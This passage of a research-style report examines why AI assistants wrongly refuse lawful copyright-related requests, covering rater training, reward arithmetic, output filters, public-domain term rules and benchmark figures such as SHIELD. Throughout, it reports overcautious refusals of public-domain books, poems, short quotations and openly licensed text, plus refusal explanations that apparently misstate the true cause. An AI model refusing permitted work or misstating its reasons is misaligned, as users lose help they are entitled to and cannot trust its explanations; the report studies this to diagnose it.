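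An extracted prompt is weaker evidence than a published one, and Anthropic revises its prompts often, so the limits may have changed since. One plausible reason for stricter limits during a web search is that the search gives the model the full text of a protected article, which it can then copy without having memorised anything. By then, the court order also required Anthropic to maintain its guardrails on lyrics, which may help explain the ban.

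### Other developers and the raters' manuals

Ahmed and colleagues tested models from six developers but used only three documents that they considered behavioural specifications, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google's document was a set of 23 rules that its subsidiary DeepMind wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. The rules cover matters such as threats, medical advice and pretending to be human, but not copyright. Even a copyright rule for a 2022 research project would be poor evidence of what Google tells the people who train Gemini.

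Meta's Llama Guard is a model that classifies requests and answers by type of harm. Meta's published definition of its intellectual property category covers responses that "may violate" a third party's rights. The word "may" makes this category very wide, since almost any quotation from a modern song may violate someone's rights until a court decides otherwise. xAI has published system prompts for its assistant, Grok. As with Claude, these show what xAI tells the finished model, but not what it told the people who rated answers during training.

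The detailed manuals that raters use are mostly confidential. However, OpenAI said that it had based parts of the 2024 draft of its Model Spec on existing RLHF documentation, so its raters probably worked from some written guidance on creators' rights, and that guidance probably resembled the published rule. OpenAI also states that the public Model Spec, though it may lack some details, is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. If so, OpenAI does not secretly instruct raters to reward a model for reproducing a protected song's full lyrics.

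Beyond that, the public text is little help. A manual might allow four lines of a song, one, or none. It might list authors whose copyright has expired, or tell raters to treat every request for a long passage as suspicious. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec doesn't include "every internal policy distinction", and a limit on quotation could be among those left out.

An outsider also cannot reconstruct the manual from a model's answers. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a change in the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and a model may generalise from its training in ways nobody intended. A model that refuses to recite Dickens might have learned to do so from raters who were told to reward such refusals, or from raters who saw only modern books.

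Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make models follow their specifications and report how well they succeed. For copyright, the most useful disclosure would be a few of the borderline cases that raters see, with the answers the company expects. Developers may hesitate to publish these because a rights holder could quote an approved answer in court.

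### Four lines of a song

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal when a model acts as the judge. Ahmed and colleagues give an example from another part of the Model Spec, where OpenAI told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judge models applied the wording but missed its purpose, and marked explanations of how to perform CPR as non-compliant because they were too specific. Those judges were models from early 2025 that have since been replaced, but Guo and Wolfe found in 2026 that their grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was more accurate when they gave it a short explanation of what compliance meant for each prompt.

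Suppose a critic reviewing an album asks an assistant for the four lines of a chorus, 28 words in all, which she plans to discuss in detail. She would have a good argument that quoting them is lawful in both the United States and Europe, although a chorus may be the heart of a short song. Her request is less clear-cut than one for a chapter of Dickens, but most editors would print the lines without much worry.

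Under OpenAI's 2024 rule, she would probably not get the four lines. The rule's one sentence doesn't forbid short quotations, but the nearest example is a flat refusal to provide lyrics, and a rater with no counterexample would tend to follow it. The 2025 version improves her chances slightly, since she hasn't asked for the "full" lyrics. Under either version, the assistant should help if she types out the lines herself and asks for an analysis, though that is of little use if she wanted to check the words.

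A limit of fifteen words, like the one for Claude's web search, would give her about two of the four lines. Numerical limits are easy to apply, and a developer can test whether its model obeys them. But copyright law contains no such number, so any limit will sometimes allow too much and sometimes too little. Two lines might be the most valuable part of the song, and all four might be lawful in her review. The choice of number is also fairly arbitrary, since her four lines come to roughly 140 characters, which is over the fifteen-word limit but under the 160-character threshold that Mueller and colleagues took from German law.

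If the developer has banned lyrics altogether, a critic can't get even a single line. Taken literally, a ban on lyrics "in any form" would also cover "Greensleeves", which has been out of copyright for centuries. A music publisher would have good reasons to prefer this rule. Users can't get around it by falsely claiming to be critics, and anyone can check whether the assistant follows it by asking for a song. But it also guarantees false refusals, because it blocks lawful requests along with unlawful ones.

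Anthropic's constitution is the most favourable to her, since it lists brief quotation as an example of legitimate use and she has a recognisable purpose. But Claude would have to treat four lines as brief, and its answer might differ for another song or on another day. A developer can make such a rule more predictable by adding worked examples, but this makes the document longer and leads to more arguments about what belongs in it.

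Several of these rules may apply to the same request, and the strictest will usually decide the answer. If a critic asked Claude to look up a chorus on the web, the 2025 instructions barred it from quoting even one line, however much the principles used in its training favoured doing so.

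## How do training and output filters produce false refusals?

When a critic asks an assistant for a chorus, the written rule affects the answer only indirectly. The answer comes from a model that the developer trained on people's judgements of many earlier requests. Separate software may also check the text before she sees it. Either can block a lawful request that the people who wrote the rule would have gladly allowed.

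### From a written rule to a refusal

Suppose a developer tells its raters that a good answer respects copyright. A rater compares two answers to a request for the lyrics of a 1990s hit. One prints the whole song, and the other declines with an apology and describes what the song is about. The rater correctly chooses the second. The next request is for a poem from the 1890s by someone the rater has never heard of. To judge it properly, the rater would have to look up when the poet died and decide which country's law applies. It is much quicker to choose the refusal again, which also looks more careful.

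The reward model then learns from these choices. If raters prefer the refusal in nine out of ten such comparisons, the reward model learns to score the refusal about 2.2 points above the full answer, since 1 / (1 + e^−2.2) is about 0.9. It is trained on the request, the two answers and the raters' choice, but not their reasons, so it learns whatever features of the text predict the choice. A book title, the word "lyrics", the phrase "full text" or the name of a famous character may predict it well if most requests containing them were about modern works. The year of the author's death would often predict it better, but users rarely mention it. When the developer trains the assistant to score well with this reward model, the assistant learns to refuse requests with those features, including lawful ones.

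Only parts of this account are documented. In 2024, OpenAI planned to guide raters with its Model Spec and to explore how far models could learn from it directly. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early RLHF work at Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful and less harmful answer without a clear list of what counted as harmful, so in practice their choices defined it. Most of the datasets companies use for this training remain private. There are no published figures on how long raters spend on a copyright question, whether they know any copyright law, or how often they prefer a refusal to a lawful answer, so the hurried rater in the example above is a plausible guess.

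Replacing the raters with a model or a checklist doesn't necessarily help. According to von Recum and colleagues, the instructions to the judging model in Anthropic's Constitutional AI used words such as "toxic" and "harmful" without defining them. OpenAI researchers later proposed breaking a policy into statements that a model can mark true or false, such as whether an answer contains threatening language, and basing the reward on the results. A similar checklist for copyright might ask whether an answer contains song lyrics, which a model can check from the text alone. Checking whether the song is still under copyright takes outside knowledge, so a designer may leave that question out.

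### A worked example

Training can produce false refusals even if every rater judges correctly, because the assistant may be unable to tell lawful requests from infringing ones. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the assistant earns +1 for lawful help, 0 for a refusal and −10 for an infringing output. If an answer has a probability p of infringing, the average reward for answering is

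(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p.

A refusal always earns 0, so answering pays only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose training gives an assistant 1 point for each lawful answer, −10 for each infringing answer and 0 for each refusal. Users ask for 100 old poems, of which 88 are in the public domain and 12 are still under copyright in a relevant jurisdiction. If the assistant can't tell which are which, answering every request scores 88 − 120 = −32 points, and refusing every request scores 0. Training therefore favours refusing all 100, and 88 of those refusals are false. An assistant that could separate the two groups would score 88 points. If only eight of the poems were under copyright, answering everything would score 92 − 80 = 12 points, so the assistant would learn to answer all 100 requests and infringe eight times. A small change in the mix of requests can reverse the assistant's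 behaviour towards the whole group.

The threshold also depends on the score for refusing. If the assistant lost a point for refusing a lawful request, answering would score higher on average whenever p was below 1/6, or about 17%, and the assistant would answer all 100 of the original requests. But raters can deduct that point only if they recognise that the request is lawful, which was the difficulty with the poem from the 1890s.

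This is the same arithmetic as for a company's legal costs, except that the developer chooses the numbers. It shows which habit the training would reward on average, and an assistant doesn't need to do the calculation when it receives a request. Real reward models give a continuous range of scores, so the switch from answering to refusing would be less abrupt.

### Learning the wrong cues

Most research on misleading cues concerns dangerous requests. XSTest, a test published in 2024, contains 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that the XSTest researchers identified "lexical overfitting" as a primary cause of false refusals, meaning that a model reacts to an alarming word whatever the sentence means. In *Refuse without Refusal*, for example, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a small Llama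 model on typical refusals. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it couldn't provide information that might cause harm.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how a model comes to react this way. They took harmful requests from a safety-training dataset and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each. For example, a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them "legally and securely". They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which initially refused few requests, to refuse the harmful originals.

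Before this training, the model refused about 4% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers lowered the rate only to 71%, even though the researchers weighted each helpful example four times as heavily as each refusal.

When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests without changing their content, the refusal rate stayed at about 71%, but when it dropped several details, the rate fell to 45%. This suggests that the model had learned to react to the subject matter as well as to particular words. In a related experiment with Llama 2, the everyday requests that the model refused had internal representations closer to those of the harmless versions than the requests it answered did. Individual words can still make a difference. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) lowered refusals of harmless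 prompts by 3 to 28 percentage points in eight open models by replacing one word with a synonym.

The ordinary helpful answers had little effect because they were mostly about other things. With about 22,000 of them in the training data, the Llama 3 model refused nearly 100% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful. With 248 examples modelled on the refused requests, it refused 59%, although it also complied with harmful requests somewhat more often. For copyright, this would mean that thousands of good answers about cooking and algebra do little to stop an assistant refusing a request for an old song. The training data would need requests for songs that the assistant should provide.

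OpenAI published a contrast of this kind about shoplifting in its 2024 announcement. It wanted the assistant to refuse a user who asks how to get away with shoplifting, but to help a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods. Both requests contain the word "shoplifting", so a model trained on the pair has to distinguish them some other way. The Model Spec doesn't pair its lyrics example with a contrasting request.

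The type of training matters too. Those results came from supervised training, in which the model imitates sample answers. After supervised training that included the 22,000 ordinary examples, the Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which no commercial developer would tolerate. Xue and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, which is closer to how developers train assistants. After reinforcement learning, the model refused none of the maths problems, but it still refused 98% of the harmless prompts that looked harmful, up from 17% before training. A developer who tested that model only on everyday tasks might not notice the problem.

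The wording of the sample refusals also affects how often a model refuses safe requests. Kim and Kim trained four small models on 256 safety examples alongside ordinary instructions. In one version, each sample refusal began with a stock apology and then gave a reason. In another, they removed the apology. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained with the apology and 71% when trained without it. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in another. Training on reasons that named the requested action led to 80% compliance on the safe prompts, compared with 66% for general reasons.

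OpenAI's 2024 example of a good answer to a request for lyrics was a stock apology that gave no reason. If Kim and Kim's result carries over to copyright, a model trained on many such answers would tend to refuse anything resembling a request for lyrics. An answer explaining that the songwriter is still alive would at least mention a fact that the law depends on.

Explaining why a request is legitimate can make a false refusal more likely. Kucherenko and colleagues gave four small open models harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, sometimes adding that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. These introductions made three of the models refuse more often, sometimes many times more. Llama 3.1 refused one of 200 prompts on sexual topics without an introduction and 15 with the supreme court one. The fourth model, Qwen 3, hardly refused anything. A critic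 who writes "this is fair use" could similarly make a refusal more likely by bringing up copyright, but the researchers did not test that.

None of these experiments involved copyright, and they used much smaller models than the leading commercial assistants. There is less direct evidence about copyright refusals. Claude 3 refused to recite Dickens, and GPT-4 gave a book's correct publication date and then claimed that the book was protected. A model that reacts to the form of a request and ignores the age of the work would be expected to make both mistakes. A developer's deliberate decision to discourage long recitations from any book could also explain them. A researcher could help separate these explanations by training an open model to refuse requests for modern lyrics, then asking both that model and a copy without the refusal training for "Greensleeves".

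### When "copyright" may not be the reason

Models also learn to write explanations for their refusals, and these explanations may be wrong. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) pasted the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages into prompts and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it. The GPT models occasionally declined on copyright grounds. In a typical reply, the model said it couldn't repeat the text "due to its length and copyright policies". Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to reproduce its text with attribution, so the researchers considered these refusals overcautious.

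Copyright also can't explain why the models refused some pages and repeated others, because all the pages came from Wikipedia and had the same licence. In September 2025, the average rate of explicit refusals ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model.

The explanations about length were also doubtful. In the first run, GPT-4.1 refused 166 requests, citing length in 103 of them. From August 2025, the researchers cut such texts to 19,000 characters, roughly the median length in their collection, and retried them. The models repeated some of the shortened texts but refused others, still citing length, even though they had repeated many longer ones. Dai and colleagues therefore questioned whether the stated reason matched what was happening inside the model.

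A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by producing words that are likely to come next. It has no record of its own processing. If "I'm sorry, but I can't" was often followed by a sentence about copyright in the training data, the model may produce one after any refusal to recite a text. This is an inference from how models generate text, and the Wikipedia experiment doesn't prove it.

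A refusal can also have several causes. Von Recum and colleagues sorted refusals into 16 categories, including one for intellectual property, and distinguished things a model should not do from things it cannot do. They couldn't make the categories mutually exclusive, because a single request can run into several obstacles. For example, an assistant asked for the whole of *Middlemarch* may mention only copyright in its reply. Correcting the model's error about copyright would not produce the book, because George Eliot's novel is too long for a single answer in most assistants and the model may not have memorised it accurately.

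The user can narrow down the cause of a refusal by changing one thing at a time. Asking for a single paragraph largely rules out length as the cause, and pasting in that paragraph for the assistant to repeat rules out recall. If the assistant still cites copyright when asked to repeat one pasted paragraph of *Middlemarch*, a mistaken copyright objection becomes a much better explanation, although a general reluctance to repeat text remains possible.

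### How output filters block lawful text

Even if the model starts to write the text, an output filter may stop it. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* documentation lists reasons a model may stop generating text, such as reaching a natural end, hitting a length limit or possibly violating safety rules. An older version of the list includes RECITATION, meaning the filter flagged the response "for unauthorized citations". Google also provides a separate field for citation information, which may identify recited text in an answer, so Google can label recited text as well as block it.

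Microsoft offers a similar filter, called protected material detection, which checks a model's output for known text such as song lyrics and news articles. Programmers have also reported that Anthropic's API, which connects their own software to Claude, blocked standard open-source licence texts. These reports are anecdotal, so they don't establish how often this happens or whether a copyright filter was responsible.

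To build a simple text-matching filter, a developer might collect texts that the model should not recite, split them into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and store every run in an index. As the model writes, the filter would look up each new run of eight words and stop the answer if it found enough matches.

Dickens's line "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" has twelve words, so it contains five overlapping runs of eight words. If all five are in the index, the filter will treat the line like one from a living novelist. The filter could let it through only if the index also recorded that the text is out of copyright. For some books, the index would need a separate entry for each country, and the filter would need a reliable way to tell where the user is.

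Text that people may lawfully copy can easily end up in such an index. A publisher might submit a new edition of *A Tale of Two Cities* because the introduction and notes are under copyright, and the developer might index Dickens's words along with them. A modern novel may quote a whole Shakespeare sonnet. If the developer builds the index from web pages, it will also contain statutes, standard contracts and open-source licences, which people are supposed to copy word for word. If a tenant uploads her lease and asks an assistant to explain it clause by clause, the answer may quote standard clauses that appear in hundreds of documents on the web, and the filter may cut it off halfway through.

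Marking public-domain texts in the index would solve only part of the problem. The critic's four lines would still match the song, because the filter compares words without taking her purpose into account. The developer could allow short matches, but would then have to choose a maximum length, which raises the same difficulties as a fifteen-word limit in a written rule.

The developer also has to decide how closely the text must match. Mueller and colleagues searched model outputs for passages from books and found 20,811 exact matches longer than 160 characters. When they allowed occasional single-word differences, they found 31,747. They checked the least certain of the extra matches by hand, and all were real reproductions, often with British spellings changed to American ones. But when they allowed two different words in a row, false matches began to appear. Matches under about 100 characters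 were also unreliable because they could be common sayings. Their program only measured copying, but the same mistakes in a live filter would block innocent text.

A lawful request fails if the model refuses it or the filter blocks the answer. Suppose the model refuses 10% of lawful requests for old poems and the filter blocks 5% of the remaining answers, so that 14.5% of requests fail. If the developer retrained the model to stop refusing these requests entirely, 5% would still fail, and users who couldn't tell that the filter was the cause might conclude that the retraining had not fully worked.

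### Telling a refusal from a filter block

The form of the reply often shows whether the model or a filter was responsible.

| What the user gets | Likely cause | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| An apology in full sentences, perhaps with an offer of a summary | The model refused | The app replaced an error with a standard message |
| An error code and no answer | Software outside the model blocked the request or the answer | A technical fault |
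| Text that stops in mid-sentence | An output filter stopped the answer | The answer reached its length limit |
| An empty answer | A filter removed the text | The model produced no text |

Dai and colleagues encountered refusals in several forms. GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary sentences. GPT-5 sometimes did too, but at other times the API returned error 400 with a message that began "Invalid prompt" and referred to safety. OpenAI's API documentation did not list that error. DeepSeek's API often returned the message "Content Exists Risk" and classified the error as an invalid request, although the researchers had formatted the request correctly. These error messages suggest that software outside the model intervened, possibly before the model had written anything. They don't indicate a copyright problem, so an error code alone is poor evidence of a copyright filter.

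Sudden stops are more suggestive of a filter when they occur in the middle of a recited passage. Such stops were common in the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but Mueller and colleagues found only seven in the November 2023 versions. OpenAI may have removed or changed a filter between the two, or the newer models may have refused before they reached the protected words. The researchers also tested Luminous, a German model that often returned empty answers for both protected and public-domain books. An outsider can't tell from an empty answer whether a filter deleted the text or the model never wrote it.

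Programmers who use Google's API directly can check the stop reason, and RECITATION is much clearer evidence of a filter than an unfinished sentence. People who use an app built on that API see only what the app's developer chose to display, which may be "Something went wrong". They can still get some evidence by rephrasing the request, because a text-matching filter should stop at the same words whenever the model writes them, whereas a model's refusal may disappear.

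## Why do models refuse works that are in the public domain?

Whether an old book is in the public domain depends on when it was published or when its author died, and on which country's law applies. An encyclopedia gives the dates, and working out whether the copyright has expired is then mostly subtraction. Yet in a 2024 test, one model declined every direct request for the openings of 100 classic books.

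### Counting the years

In the United States, copyright in most works published before 1978 lasts for 95 years after publication and ends with the calendar year. A novel from 1930 was therefore under copyright until 31 December 2025, and anyone could copy it from the next morning. According to My Modern Met's *What's Entering the Public Domain 2026*, works from 1931 follow in 2027. In any year Y, a work of this kind is free if

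year of publication < Y − 95,

so in 2026 everything from before 1931 passes. Among the books that became free in January, LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025) lists William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* and the first four Nancy Drew novels.

Some later American books are also in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright. For books published before 1964, the owner had to renew after 28 years or lose the copyright. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a project to find the unrenewed books in records digitised by the New York Public Library. A language model extracts the details from each entry, and it got 96.58% of titles right but only 87.66% of dates. An assistant answering from memory can't check those records, so it can't safely work out the copyright status of an obscure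 American novel from 1950, and a cautious answer is reasonable.

The usual term in the European Union and the United Kingdom is the author's life plus seventy years, to the end of the calendar year. In 2026, this puts a work in the public domain there if its author died in 1955 or earlier. Albert Einstein died in 1955, and KPQ's *Public Domain Culture 2026* notes that some of his works are now in the public domain in Europe.

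The American copyright term for these older works runs from publication and the European term from the author's death, so a book can be in the public domain in one place and still under copyright in the other.

| Book | Published | Author died | Free in the US from | Free under life plus seventy from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Maltese Falcon* (Dashiell Hammett) | 1930 | 1961 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2032 |
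| *The Murder at the Vicarage* (Agatha Christie) | 1930 | 1976 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2047 |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (George Orwell) | 1949 | 1950 | 1 January 2045 | 1 January 2021 |

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has been in the public domain in Britain since 2021, because copyright there lasts for 70 years after the author's death. In the United States, where the book is protected for 95 years from publication, it will remain under copyright until 2045. If an assistant refuses to recite the opening on copyright grounds, that is a false refusal for a user in Britain but not for one in the United States.

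Hammett's novel may be the same case in reverse, though this is less certain than the table suggests. European countries often protect a foreign work no longer than its country of origin does, so copyright in *The Maltese Falcon* may have ended in much of Europe on the same day as in the United States. Germany is usually treated as an exception because of an 1892 treaty. A refusal to recite the novel is therefore false for an American user, but may or may not be false for a European one. Christie's novel is a clearer example of the reverse case, because she was British and her own country still protects it.

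### Translations, editions and recordings

An assistant that has the right dates for a work may still have the wrong dates for the text the user wants. KPQ points out that Sigmund Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents* is now public "in its original German". James Strachey's well-known English translation dates from 1961 and has its own copyright. An assistant can give an American user the German text or its own new translation, but not several pages of Strachey's.

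The introduction and notes in a new edition have their own copyright too, but they are easy to separate from the old text. Revised texts are harder because old and new wording are mixed. The publisher of the Nancy Drew books began rewriting the early ones in 1959, so the 1930 version of *The Secret of the Old Clock* is in the public domain in the United States, but the rewritten one is not. A user who asks for the first chapter probably doesn't know that there are two versions, and the model may have memorised a mixture of both.

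*The Maltese Falcon* entered the US public domain in stages because it first ran as a magazine serial, starting in 1929. The 1929 instalments entered a year before the book, so Emory Libraries' *Works from 1930 enter the US public domain* specifies "the full book version".

A song's recording has a separate copyright from its words and music. LLRX reports that American copyright expired in January 2026 on recordings from 1925 and on compositions from 1930, including "I Got Rhythm" and "Georgia on My Mind". Ray Charles's 1960 recording of "Georgia on My Mind" is still under copyright, but an assistant that prints the lyrics doesn't copy his performance, so an American user can lawfully have them.

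### What SHIELD measured

The most detailed figures on public-domain refusals come from SHIELD, a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, and describe models that their developers have since replaced. The benchmark includes 100 public-domain books and 100 public-domain poems. It also includes 50 protected books, the protected lyrics of 100 heavily streamed songs, and 20 books whose status varies by country. The researchers chose famous works because models were likely to have seen them in training, and they checked the copyright status of each title by hand. The public-domain books range from *Hamlet* to Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence* (1920).

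Each model received two kinds of prompt. One was a direct request for the first 100 words of a named book, or for a named poem or song. The other was the first 50 words of the text with no instruction, to test whether the model would continue it. Each refusal rate below is the average across the two kinds of prompt.

| Model | Protected books | Public-domain books | Protected lyrics | Public-domain poems |
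|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 2.0% | 58.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0% | 3.5% | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 17.0% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused an average of 75% of requests for both protected and public-domain books. It refused every direct request in both groups, so it must also have refused half of the pasted openings in each group. On this evidence, whether a book was still under copyright made no difference to how often Claude 3 Haiku refused.

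GPT-4o did far better, refusing 98% of direct requests for protected books and almost none for public-domain ones, even though the requests differed only in title and author. GPT-4o could therefore tell the two groups apart, but it may have done so without knowing any copyright law. Most of the public-domain books were from the nineteenth century or earlier and the protected ones were modern bestsellers, so a model that only recognised classics would score just as well.

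The comparison between songs and poems is weaker still. Liu and colleagues asked for "the lyrics of the song" or "the poem", so a model could have told them apart by the word "lyrics". GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 95% of direct requests for lyrics but only 18% of those for protected books, which suggests that the type of work strongly affected its refusals. The benchmark contains no public-domain songs, so it doesn't test whether GPT-4o would print one such as "Greensleeves".

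Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for public-domain texts more often than requests for copyrighted ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that it couldn't tell the two apart. A safety filter may also have contributed, because the researchers counted blocked answers as refusals. A filter that looks for recited text would catch accurate recitations most often, and Gemini recited the old poems more accurately than the song lyrics. Its longest unbroken match with the original averaged 28 words for poems and 8 for lyrics.

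The refusal rates may also include some cases where the model was only admitting that it didn't remember the text. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, including "I do not have the information" as well as "I apologize". A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that users got what they asked for. Mistral 7B refused only 1% of prompts for public-domain books, but the longest match between its output and the real text averaged fewer than four words.

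A few of the benchmark's labels are doubtful as well. It lists "The Highwayman" as a public-domain poem, but its author, Alfred Noyes, died in 1958, so it is under copyright in Britain until the end of 2028. "This Is Just To Say", by William Carlos Williams, dates from 1934 and may still be under copyright in the United States, depending on whether anyone renewed the copyright. The benchmark also lists Stendhal's *The Red and the Black* as a public-domain book, but he wrote it in French, and the status of an English version depends on who translated it. A handful of bad labels can't explain a refusal rate of 81%, but they could matter for a model like GPT-4o, whose 1.5% refusal rate for poems amounts to about three refusals in 200 prompts.

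### How a model can get the status wrong

Several mistakes about copyright would lead a model to refuse a public-domain work. The simplest is using an outdated cut-off date. For twenty years after Congress extended copyright terms in 1998, the American cut-off stayed the same, and works published before 1923 were free to use. Since 2019 it has moved forward every January. A model's training text was written over decades, so it probably contains "before 1923" far more often than "before 1931". It also contains many pages that correctly described *The Maltese Falcon* as protected when they were written. Unless the system prompt includes today's date, the model may also be unable to calculate the current cut-off.

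Researchers make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues give 1 January 1924 as the American cut-off in their guidance on copyright status, which was right in 2019 but five years out of date by 2024. This may be why their list of 20 books with varying copyright status includes Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* (1925) and *To the Lighthouse* (1927). By 2024 both novels were in the public domain in the United States because of their publication dates, and in Britain and the EU because Woolf died in 1941. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* gives 1929 as the latest publication year in the American public domain, which was correct in January 2025 but out of date by January 2026.

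A model may also treat an author's fame as a sign of copyright. For example, Agatha Christie's books still sell, and her estate still licenses them. If raters rewarded refusals to recite her later novels, a model could easily learn to refuse anything with her name on it. Those refusals would be mistaken in the United States for her first ten crime novels, from *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* to *The Murder at the Vicarage*, which are in the public domain there. SHIELD can't show how common this mistake is, because almost every work in it is famous. Comparing these works with forgotten books of the same age would help, but the researcher would have to paste in the text, since models are unlikely to have memorised it.

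Models are most likely to confuse an edition with the work when a copyright notice is visible. In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models images of protected text and asked them to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate it. Claude 3.7 refused 6.7% of these requests on average without a notice, and 28.2% when the prompt included the work's own copyright notice as text. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 61.7% to 72.6%, while the rates of several other models hardly changed.

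In that experiment the notices were accurate, so the extra refusals were what the researchers wanted. But a modern paperback of Dickens also has a copyright notice, usually for its introduction and notes. A student who photographs the copyright page along with the first chapter and asks for a translation could be refused because of a notice that doesn't apply to the chapter. The researchers' safeguard, CopyGuard, could make this mistake, because it starts by treating any material with a copyright notice as protected. They report that it caused no refusals in a small test on non-copyrighted material, but a public-domain text with a publisher's notice attached is a harder case.

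A developer that serves the whole world and doesn't check where its users are might deliberately apply the strictest country's law and withhold any book that is protected anywhere. GPT-4o refused 80% of direct requests for SHIELD's 20 books of varying copyright status, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 5%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o was more aware of copyright. A strictest-country rule would also produce a high refusal rate, as would a tendency to treat any twentieth-century novel as protected. The published rates don't show which four books GPT-4o didn't refuse, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

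Taken literally, a strictest-country rule would block many works. Liu and colleagues mention that some countries protect works for a hundred years after the author's death. H. G. Wells died in 1946, so under that term *The Time Machine*, published in 1895, would be off limits until 2047. Liu and colleagues also mention *Peter Pan*. Its copyright has expired, but British law gives a London children's hospital a permanent right to royalties, so a sufficiently cautious model would never recite the play. Liu and colleagues suggest restricting texts by the user's location instead, as Netflix does with films. That would remove most of these refusals if the developer had a reliable list for each country.

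Models sometimes state the right publication date and still conclude that the book is protected. One possible reason is the order in which they write. A model that begins with an apology has already refused by the time it reaches the publication date, and the rest of the answer tends to fit the refusal. Newer models often work through a problem before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out from the date whether the copyright has expired. It is not known whether they do this.

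A model may refuse a request on copyright grounds without judging the work's copyright status. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a pattern of internal activity connected with copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model. When they amplified this pattern, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

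### Do models know which works are free?

A high refusal rate doesn't show whether a model fails to identify a book as public domain or identifies it correctly and refuses anyway. There appears to be no published test in which models from 2025 or 2026 are asked for a work's copyright status and then for its text.

Liu and colleagues came closest to explaining these refusals, with an experiment on three small open models. In their main test, none of the three refused more than 4% of requests for the 100 public-domain books. The researchers then added a preface saying that the material was copyrighted and that the model must not copy any of it word for word. With the preface, Llama 2 refused 64% of the requests, Llama 3 refused 96%, and Mistral refused all of them.

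The researchers concluded that models can't tell copyrighted from public-domain text when the prompt labels the text as copyrighted. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result, because the preface contained an order as well as a false statement, and a model that can identify *Hamlet* as public domain might still obey the order. But the experiment does show that a developer could easily cause false refusals by accident. For example, a general warning about copyrighted material in a system prompt might stop an assistant from reciting Shakespeare.

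Xu and colleagues argue that the models they studied lack up-to-date knowledge of copyright status. They also report that models trained further to respect copyright still couldn't judge that status accurately, and often rejected whatever material they were given. This fits the experiments on refusal training, in which models learned to refuse a whole subject. But Xu and colleagues' main tests used only protected material, so they don't show how often models refuse public-domain works.

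The closest evidence on newer models is the Wikipedia experiment by Dai and colleagues. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but those figures cover refusals for every reason, and Dai and colleagues didn't separately count refusals that cited copyright. Legal reasons in general, which also included defamation and classified information, were far more common in GPT-5's refusals than in GPT-4.1's.

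The models were also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the 3,121 pages in some rounds and refused them in others, and GPT-5 did the same with 62, although the text and its licence hadn't changed.

These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show whether a newer model would recite the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* from memory. The models were repeating Wikipedia text, which is openly licensed rather than in the public domain. The prompt included the text, so they didn't have to recall it or use an author's dates to work out whether copyright had expired.

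Two of Agatha Christie's novels, *The Murder at the Vicarage* (1930) and *The Sittaford Mystery* (1931), would make a good direct test. They share a genre and are about equally old, but in 2026 only the first is in the public domain in the United States. A researcher could tell the model the date and the user's country, ask whether each book is in the public domain there, and then ask for the first hundred words of each. The correct answers for the second book will change on 1 January 2027, when it enters the US public domain.

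## How do assistants treat fan fiction and stories with existing characters?

The right dates are enough to work out whether *The Murder at the Vicarage* is in the public domain, but not whether a new story about a living author's characters is lawful. Such a story is probably a derivative work, which in the United States needs the owner's permission unless it is fair use. American courts don't appear to have ruled on an ordinary fan story posted online for free. Many refusals in this category are therefore contestable rather than plainly false.

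### Who owns a character?

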